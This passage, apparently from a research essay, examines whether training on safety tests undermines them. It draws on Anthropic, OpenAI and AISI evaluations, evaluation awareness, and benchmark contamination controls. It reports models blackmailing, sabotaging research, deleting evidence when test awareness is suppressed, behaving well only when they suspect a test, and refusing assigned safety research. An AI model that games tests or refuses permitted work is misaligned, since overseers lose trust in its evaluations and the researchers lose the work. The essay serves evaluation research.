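Suppose a woman wants to give a large sum of money to a French speaker, and tests strangers in the street by asking them to translate one sentence. The first to translate it correctly probably speaks French. But if she had already put up a poster showing the sentence and the reward, that person may simply have looked up the translation. A similar risk arises when developers train a model against a monitor, because the model may learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

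If training teaches misaligned models to pass a safety test, the test loses its value no matter how many questions it has. Lengthening the test reduces the statistical bias from choosing among models with a reused test set, but that is a separate problem.

Holding back a weak test achieves little. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests can provide stronger evidence. In the original example, a model that passes two such tests has a 90% chance of being aligned if the tests' errors are independent. They may not be, since a misaligned model that can fool one test is probably better than average at fooling another.

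Real developers do something between trying random ideas until a model passes the test and training on the test directly. They use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and they usually push the score as high as they can instead of stopping at the first pass. This kind of search can also find models that pass the test without being aligned, though probably less efficiently than training that computes an update from every failure.

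### When training on the test pays

One published reply to the example points out that both policies obey the same equation. Let A mean that the model is aligned, T that it passes the test, and m the training method:

P(A|T, m) / P(¬A|T, m) = P(T|A, m) / P(T|¬A, m) × P(A|m) / P(¬A|m)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, and every term depends on the training method. Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models pass. The example assumes that nothing else changes, but training on the test might also make more of the models aligned, which would raise the second factor, the prior odds. Training on the test raises the odds that a model that passes is aligned whenever it multiplies the prior odds by more than it divides the likelihood ratio.

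The table adds two invented cases to the original pair.

| Policy | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on it, with no other benefit | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Train on it, with some benefit | 30% | 100% | 50% | 46% | 1.5 |
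| Train on it, with a large benefit | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |

In the last case, every model passes the test, so it has become useless as a test, but the developer is better off than if she had held it back.

Training on a test might produce this benefit if it happens early. A weak model may be unable to pass by pretending, so it could reduce the penalty only by changing how it actually behaves. If a model's values become hard to change later, the effect of this early training could last. A capable model with settled goals might instead respond to the same penalty by learning to pretend. This account is a possibility raised in the reply, and nobody has shown that large models develop this way.

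Training on a badly chosen test can also lower the prior odds that a model is aligned. Suppose a developer rewards models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly honest model with small faults loses points for confessing them, while a model that never admits anything gets a perfect score. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, discarding the models that fail leaves a larger share of misaligned models.

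The reply also questions the assumption that the example mostly depended on. Even if a misaligned model that fails the test has a close neighbour that passes, the penalty may not move it there, because training also depends on the rest of the objective. If the rest already strongly favours the model that fails, a small penalty changes little.

A developer who holds the test back must also be able to afford the models she discards. If a training run costs billions of dollars, she may have to accept whatever the first or second run produces, and the prior odds then matter more to her than the quality of the test. The reply recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas work, then using the best idea in the full-scale run. This assumes that what works in a cheap run also works in an expensive one.

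The equation is an identity, so it can't be wrong, but it doesn't supply the numbers. A developer who trains on her test needs to know how far the prior odds rose. She would see a high pass rate on that test whether or not they rose, so she needs a second test that she didn't train on.

### Training ideas that fail together

The proof of the 50% figure requires each attempt to be independent, but training ideas are not. The same people tend to think of them, and most involve similar models and data. They may also succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it is hard.

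The extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is now evidence about all the other ideas. With k failures before the first pass, the odds that the passing model is aligned are

(1/9)ᵏ

to 1. One earlier failure lowers the chance from 50% to 10%, and two lower it to about 1.2%. If the developer keeps going until something passes, she ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time overall, no more often than in the pessimistic estimate for training on the test. Every model she could have trained was equally aligned or misaligned, and she only waited for the test to make a mistake.

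Real cases presumably fall between full independence and this extreme. Discarding failures helps most when some ideas work and others don't. A report that a model passed a held-back test should therefore state how many earlier models failed it and how similar they were to the one that passed.

### Four ways to fix the blackmail problem

After Claude 4 blackmailed people in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, the company tried both training that closely resembled the test and training that didn't. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it further, then measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to do something wrong. The model could blackmail somebody in the first, sabotage a competing AI's research in the second, and frame a person for a crime in the third. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved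 22% of the time on average.

The first and most obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas that Claude had generated to resemble the test. A judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, although all of them showed the desired behaviour in a very similar situation. Filtering with Anthropic's model for predicting human preferences was even less effective, probably because that model was a poor judge of such cases.

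Next they tried to improve the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to reject deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant now tended to reason about its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. With the best set of instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

In the most distant dataset, the AI advises a user about a dilemma instead of facing one itself. For example, the user asks whether to work around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave.

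| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test dilemmas, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test dilemmas, better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-test dilemmas, better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets differ in size but look equally good on the honeypots alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. On this assessment, training on near-test dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, and the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic calls training near the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

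Near-test training lowered the likelihood ratio in the equation and did little to raise the prior odds. The advice dataset seems to have raised the prior odds. It probably also left the honeypots more useful as a test than near-test training did, because a model that had only learned to give good advice would have had no practice at resisting the honeypots' temptations itself.

Some of the advice dataset's advantage in the wider assessment may come from better answers rather than from the unfamiliar setting. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match the relevant part of the constitution, but the near-test dilemmas did not get the same rewriting. Without this step, the advice dataset reduced misbehaviour only to 19%, which is worse than the plain near-test transcripts achieved.

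Kutasov and colleagues also used honeypot scores to decide which dataset variants to pursue, and they describe trying many variants as one of the most important parts of the work. Luck in the selection can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could easily explain small differences among the leading variants. For example, leaving out the step in which Claude improved the users' questions gave 2%, which is within the error bars of the full method.

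Anthropic describes the honeypots as held out, because it no longer trains its released models on anything similar. They are not a held-out test set in the strict sense, because their scores influenced the choice of training material. The wider assessment is closer to one, at least in this comparison, but Anthropic also consults it during development.

Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and its results fit the pattern from the experiments on Sonnet 4. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways.

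### Documents about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's chat-based safety training did not prepare it to act as an agent, so in that role it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

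They therefore tried to change those expectations directly. They continued pretraining on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written with blackmail in mind. A large collection of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the improvement remained after reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which increased it further.

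OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less encouraging experiment with a similar idea. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later training. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions:

- one trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action
- one trained on as many documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action
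- one with no such documents

All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have confounded the comparison. The researchers gave them tests that were progressively less similar to the documents.

On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the versions scored in the expected order. The difference was clearest on the questions closest to the documents and smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In conversation, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on all but two tests. In tests with agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

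On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the version trained on stories of misaligned AIs unexpectedly behaved better than the version trained on stories of aligned ones. On every conversational test, both versions did at least as well as the version trained without the stories. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may have made alignment more prominent to the model. It says they may also have made the models better at recognising tests, but the experiment did not check this.

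The two companies' findings conflict less than they appear to. The blackmail scenario was one of the two conversational tests on which OpenAI's versions clearly differed, and the aligned documents helped there. A researcher who had run only that scenario would have agreed with Anthropic that the documents work, and would have missed that they had no effect on nearly every other test. Anthropic did run other tests, and its experiments differed from OpenAI's in several ways, including its use of documents about Claude's own constitution and its combining them with safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. OpenAI studied one collection of documents at one stage of training, so its result does not rule out other versions of the method.

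### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A narrowly trained model can then follow the simple rule of behaving well whenever the situation looks like a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can complicate an otherwise excellent result.

Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of honeypots on Sonnet 4.5, which took a deceptive action twice. But the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. In one conversation, a simulated user kept abandoning strong political opinions as soon as the model disagreed, and the model said that people don't change their minds like that and that it was probably being tested.

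Outside testers got similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version of the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that the model clearly referred to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The model never engaged in strategic deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because it was aware of being tested.

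A developer can't rule out test awareness by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asks, if a model voices suspicion in 20% of cases, how far anyone can trust the other 80%, since it may have had the same suspicion there without saying so. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, and warns that such reasoning may not stay readable in what a model writes.

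### Did the training cause the awareness?

The argument that Anthropic's safety training made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of tests, and that this improved its scores, goes as follows:

1. Anthropic trained the model on scenarios very similar to some of its safety tests.
2. In such training, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test earns the same reward as a model that always behaves well.
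3. The model's awareness of tests grew during this training.
4. When researchers suppressed the awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.
5. So the training probably improved the scores partly by teaching the model to recognise tests.

The evidence for step 3 includes both the model's internal signals and what it wrote. Anthropic's researchers compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals down into features that people can interpret. On the near-test dilemmas, the feature that grew most responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text and for fiction also grew on some honeypots. The researchers also reviewed behaviour during training and found that the model commented on being tested mostly in environments that involved high-stakes decisions by agents.

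This does not show that the near-test dilemmas were the cause. Anthropic has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them, and it says it lacks a complete picture. It does expect a connection with expanding its safety training to situations like those in the tests. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* expects awareness of tests to be the default in modern models trained on reinforcement learning tasks. If that is right, Sonnet 4.5 might have become aware of tests even without the near-test dilemmas.

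*Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that training o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming reduced scheming about thirtyfold. The models also became more aware of their situation during the training, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests.

However, when AISI's testers asked Sonnet 4.5 outright whether a situation was a test, it was no better at answering than its predecessors. Training may therefore have made the model more likely to consider whether it is being tested without making it much better at recognising tests. That would still be enough for step 5, because a model's behaviour depends on what it considers, not only on what it could work out if asked.

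### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic's researchers tested step 4 by changing the model's internal signals while it ran. They identified 14 directions in those signals that seemed related to tests, fiction or unreality, and pushed the signals the opposite way. They found one direction by subtracting the signals for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

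On 100 near-test dilemmas, the unaltered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made these mentions less frequent. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% in the worst case, but for most directions it was 1–5% or stayed at zero. Changing ten unrelated features by the same amount produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase.

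In one dilemma, company emails revealed that the AI had been sharing confidential techniques with students, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence unnoticed. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete it. With one of the directions suppressed, it completed its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour without appearing in the text.

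Anthropic says in its defence that even the altered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same dilemmas. The size of the effect varied widely among the tests.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | Sonnet 4.5, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-test dilemmas | about 11% | 0% | at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | over 40% | 0% | at most a few per cent |

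The research sabotage test is strong evidence that most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 did not come from recognising the test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in all 50 scenarios, but suppressing its awareness of testing brought back only a small part of the misbehaviour seen in Sonnet 4. In a third test, about financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without the suppression.

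The near-test dilemmas give much less reassurance. The suppression with the worst result brought back most of the misbehaviour that had disappeared since Sonnet 4, raising Sonnet 4.5's rate to 9%, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4. With 100 prompts, that difference could easily be chance. The 9% is the worst of 14 attempts, so it is a cautious figure for these particular interventions, but they may not have removed all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on very similar dilemmas, which Sonnet 4 had not, so it might have behaved well out of habit even if it had believed the situation was real.

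Awareness seemed to matter most in the test closest to the training material. We would expect this if training caused the awareness, but two tests are too few to establish a pattern.

Suppressing awareness of being tested had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which then sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 in the near-test dilemmas. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to awareness. That is plausible, but the later training might also have made good behaviour in these dilemmas more automatic without making it more general.

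The wider audits are a better check on general behaviour. In 50 of them, suppressing some of the directions made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but no setting made it worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Most of the additional misbehaviour was this kind of compliance, and the researchers saw no sign that the model pursued a hidden goal once it thought nobody was testing it. Recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also reports that the results don't suggest secret misalignment.

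Even if the mechanism is harmless, it distorts the score, because a model that behaves better when something reminds it of its principles will behave worse when nothing does. Anthropic also cites evidence from outside artificial scenarios. Its staff used early versions of the model widely for ordinary work, and a monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, found no increase in concerning behaviour. Ordinary work seldom offers temptations as strong as those in the honeypots, so this is better evidence about everyday conduct than about conduct in rare crises.

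There is fairly strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well overall as earlier Claude models. The evidence for a near-zero rate of misbehaviour outside the tests is much weaker, because training on material similar to the tests and the model's awareness of being tested could both have produced the same scores.

### An outside test with less obvious scenarios

AISI later tried to make its safety tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In each scenario, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the task, whether the research would change the assistant itself, and whether a person was present.

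They distinguish two sources of awareness. A model may notice that the environment looks artificial, for example because a tool returns implausible output, or that the task is unusual, such as being asked to make its own successor less concerned with self-preservation. To separate the two, the researchers took ordinary coding tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code, replayed them in the simulated environment, and asked models to pick out the simulations. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time, which suggests that the environment was convincing. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, and often cited the high stakes as the reason.

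A test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the model meets the same kind of task in real use, it should be just as suspicious there, and its behaviour in the test will still be representative. But companies may not yet give models such tasks, so nobody knows how the models would react to real ones.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A judge model flagged a few cases, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. They objected to its aims or to helping train themselves, or wanted more human oversight. A model that refuses a task cannot secretly sabotage it, so these refusals make this a weaker test of the claim that the model would not sabotage research it had agreed to do. The refusals also obstruct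 safety research directly.

The study also provides evidence on whether training caused Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. We would expect this difference if training on near-test dilemmas was partly responsible, because Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.5 on them. But Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests when asked, so a model that mentions tests less often is not necessarily worse at recognising them.

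The testing tool introduces selection because the AI model running each scenario can return to an earlier point and try again if the model under test refuses or becomes suspicious. The last attempt therefore tends to show less awareness of being tested than the average attempt. Souly and colleagues report results for both, so readers can see how much the retries matter.

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it is confident of success. Such a model would behave well in every scenario where sabotage looked risky, whether or not the developer had trained on the test. AISI's tests built from real use have more convincing settings, but they can't yet create a real situation in which a model has both a strong reason to do harm and good grounds to think nobody will notice.

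## How evaluation data are kept apart from training

Developers who hold out a test have to keep its questions out of their training data. They also have to keep its scores from the people who choose among their models, and what they learned from those scores from the people who design the next model. Each common method does only part of this.

| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
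| Filtering the training data | Exact copies of test questions | Reworded copies, practice on similar tasks, any use of the scores |
| Canary strings | Files that still carry the string, if developers look for it | Copies without the string, practice on similar tasks, any use of the scores |
| Private test sets | Training on the questions | Training on the public sources behind them, practice on similar tasks, repeated testing |
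| Questions written after the training cutoff | Training on the questions before the test | Familiar patterns, training of later models |
| One-time competitions | Repeated feedback from the final test | Practice on similar tasks, clues left in the data by mistake |
| Custody by a third party | The developer's free access to questions and answers | Whatever passes through the developer's servers, lessons from published results |
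| Walls between training and evaluation teams | Informal hints from evaluators to designers | Scores that reach the people who direct both teams |
| Tests drawn from real use | Artificial scenes that a model can recognise as tests | Training on the same conversations, kinds of use missing from the sample |

### Filters and canary strings

Developers can delete any training data that match a benchmark's questions, but published filters miss most reworded copies.

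A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file they publish. Developers can remove any document that contains the code from their training data without knowing anything about the benchmark. If a model can recite the code, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. That document may have been a web page about the benchmark, so recitation doesn't prove that the model saw the questions. The method also depends on developers looking for the code, and somebody who pastes a question into a forum will rarely paste the code with it.

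Neither method restricts what developers do with scores. A developer whose training data contain nothing from a benchmark can still test 20 checkpoints on it and keep the one that scores highest.

### Questions nobody has answered yet

A question written after a developer has finished collecting training data can't be in those data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski et al., 2025) describes LiveBench, which takes new questions every week from sources such as recent news and papers and keeps the latest ones private.

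Scores on fresh questions are hard to compare over time. Suppose one model scores 70% on January's questions and a later model scores 74% on June's. The later model may be better, or June's questions may be easier. An evaluator can settle this by running the older model on June's questions, if its developer still offers it. Running the later model on January's questions is not a reliable alternative, because it may have trained on them.

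Some competitions go further and use questions that nobody can answer when the entries close. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems that programmers reported during that time. Each entrant gets one final score, so nobody can tune a model to it.

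Even new data can contain clues to the answers. In a competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could work out the labels from the files' timestamps. The organisers had also generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background, which left a small but detectable difference.

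Sculley and colleagues want the field to treat competitions as its gold standard, and would give up exact reproducibility to get robust results. Most of them work for the competition site Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is strong for comparing entries at one date, but readers can't learn from a competition result how a model released the following year would have done.

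*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two of the problems, or 3%. No developer could have trained on the answers, because the problems were unsolved. But once someone publishes a model's proof, later models can train on it, so that problem no longer provides the same protection.

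### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, the test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In the third, released in March 2026, the test taker plays small games without instructions. The foundation divides these games into three sets, as described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

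| Set | Games | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Showing what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize and, during a test, the servers of the model's developer | Scoring closed models |
| Private | 55 | A very small number of trusted partners | Scoring the official competition |

The private set has the best protection. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, calls the competition's private set "theoretically free from leakage". Entries ran on it without internet access. This excluded GPT, Claude and other models that run only on their developers' servers, as ARC Prize notes, so the private set can't test the models that most people use.

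Keeping the test tasks secret was not enough to protect the first version of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them. By the formula for models fixed in advance, these scores have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Entrants could also adapt their programs after each score, which makes the possible error larger. A program such as Thresholdout could have limited this feedback, but it would have needed far more than 100 tasks.

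A developer can also train on the tested task without seeing any private items. One way is to have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened, by accident or design, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. It cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. ARC tasks use this numbering, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but not that the private tasks leaked, because the public tasks use the same numbering.

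ARC Prize responded by making the private games of the third version deliberately unlike the public ones. It also keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a game, is a subtler problem. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The 97.1% score therefore depended heavily on the people who designed the harness.

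### Reading the gap between public and hidden scores

An evaluator with both public and hidden tasks can compare a system's scores on the two. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system tuned on the 120 public evaluation tasks. It scored 76.1% on those tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and the paper presents the 3.2-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting.

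The gap is too uncertain to show much. If both sets are random samples of 120 equally difficult tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the true loss could be from nothing to about 14 points. The paper also reports 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and says the designers had no exposure to that benchmark. But they had used ARC-AGI-2's public training tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* says those tasks came from ARC-AGI-1.

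ARC Prize accepts a new open-source submission only if its two scores are close enough, which for ARC-AGI-2 means within 3 points. Under the same rough assumption about chance, more than half of honest systems would fail this check, though matching the sets carefully for difficulty would lower that share.

A small gap can also have opposite explanations. The designers of the system above took it as a sign that they had not overfitted to the public tasks, but ARC Prize warns that if the gap shrinks over the years, developers may be overfitting to the semi-private tasks too.

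The comparison needs a reliable measure of the two sets' relative difficulty, and ARC-AGI-3 has no settled one. The original paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects lower scores on the public games.

### What a developer's interface exposes

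A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so anyone who tests it has to send the questions there. For the grid puzzles, ARC Prize has to send the examples and the test grid. It doesn't have to send the correct answer, but a developer who kept the puzzle could work it out. For the games, a full log would contain every screen the model saw and every move it made, so a log of a successful run would contain a solution.

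ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain data from its semi-private set. It also turns off web search, which could leak tasks to other sites, and replaces the benchmark roughly once a year. It calls the set semi-private because it concedes that some leakage is still possible. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked once anyone sends it to a model over a network, so under their stricter rule the semi-private set could be used for only one test.

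These agreements can conflict with other safety measures. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic applied a data retention rule to its most capable class of models, even for previously exempt organisations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes a new system that Anthropic says will eventually give customers the protections of zero retention while guarding against misuse. Until developers have such a system, an outside evaluator may have to either expose her test or leave a model untested.

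Readers can't check a score on hidden tasks themselves. ARC Prize publishes its testing software, discloses its donors (some of them AI companies), and has a panel of academics review its methods, though not individual results.

### FrontierMath and its holdout set

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with money from OpenAI. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but disclosed OpenAI's involvement only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, because their contract required OpenAI's permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying.

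Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

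Critics objected that OpenAI could see most of a test on which it was reporting record scores. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch's reply that there was "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". That wording covers training on the problems but doesn't mention using them to choose between models or decide what to work on next. A statement from OpenAI's side went further, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

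Separating the people who hold a test from the people who build the model would make such a statement easier to keep to. But outsiders can't observe that separation, and someone who manages both groups usually sees the scores. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

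The holdout set now allows a direct comparison. FrontierMath has a main part, Tiers 1–3, and a harder part, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* give these results:

| Model and part | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
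| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, as we would expect if it had trained on them, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems. Epoch reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

These results don't suggest that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but they can't rule it out. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier, which could hide an unfair gain on the other 28. Epoch could check by making the same comparison for models from other companies, which have no access to either group of problems.

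The two holdouts also differ in strength. For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems and the solutions to all but 53, so it could have experts solve those 53 or train on similar problems. For Tier 4, Epoch withholds 20 problems entirely. But Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on them by entering them by hand on the ChatGPT website, so their text went through OpenAI's servers.

Restricting access to test problems does not prevent a model from finding older public material that contains part of an answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

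Keeping a benchmark secret also makes its errors harder to find. In June 2026, 19 months after Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark. The comparisons above used the uncorrected version. Only 12 problems were public, so few outsiders could have noticed the errors. Errors in public problems can also go unnoticed, as happened with SWE-bench Pro.

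### Conversations from real use

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a model on real conversations. Such tests have no answer key to leak, and a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. But recent conversations are private, and usually only the developer has them.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether old public conversations could be used to predict how models misbehave in real use. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users of earlier OpenAI models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

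1. They sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and removed the final reply from each.
2. Each of five recent OpenAI models wrote a new final reply.
3. A judge model looked for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or lying about tools.
4. The researchers compared the rate of each with the rate in at least 200,000 or so real conversations with the same model.

With 100,000 conversations, the method has a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000. It can also reveal faults that arose after the conversations took place. For example, GPT-5.1 had started calling its search tool as if it were a calculator, and it did this about as often in the old conversations as in real use.

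For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. Suppose a developer will release a model only if some bad behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, and the predicted rate is 0.03%. If the true rate were three times higher, it would be 0.09%, just inside the limit, but if it were 11 times higher, it would be 0.33%.

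The method was much less accurate for behaviour involving tool use and independent work, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat is mostly short chats, two thirds of them with no more than two messages from the user, so it contains little that resembles such work.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. The second explanation would make Petri's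 scores weaker evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

Two problems limit how far outsiders can rely on this method. Developers can train on WildChat because it is public, and a model trained on those conversations might behave better in them than elsewhere. The study compared its predictions with rates in real use, but it measured both with the same safety checks, so both would miss any kind of misconduct that the judge overlooks. Outsiders can't check the real-use rates because only OpenAI has the conversations behind them.

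### What reports disclose about separation

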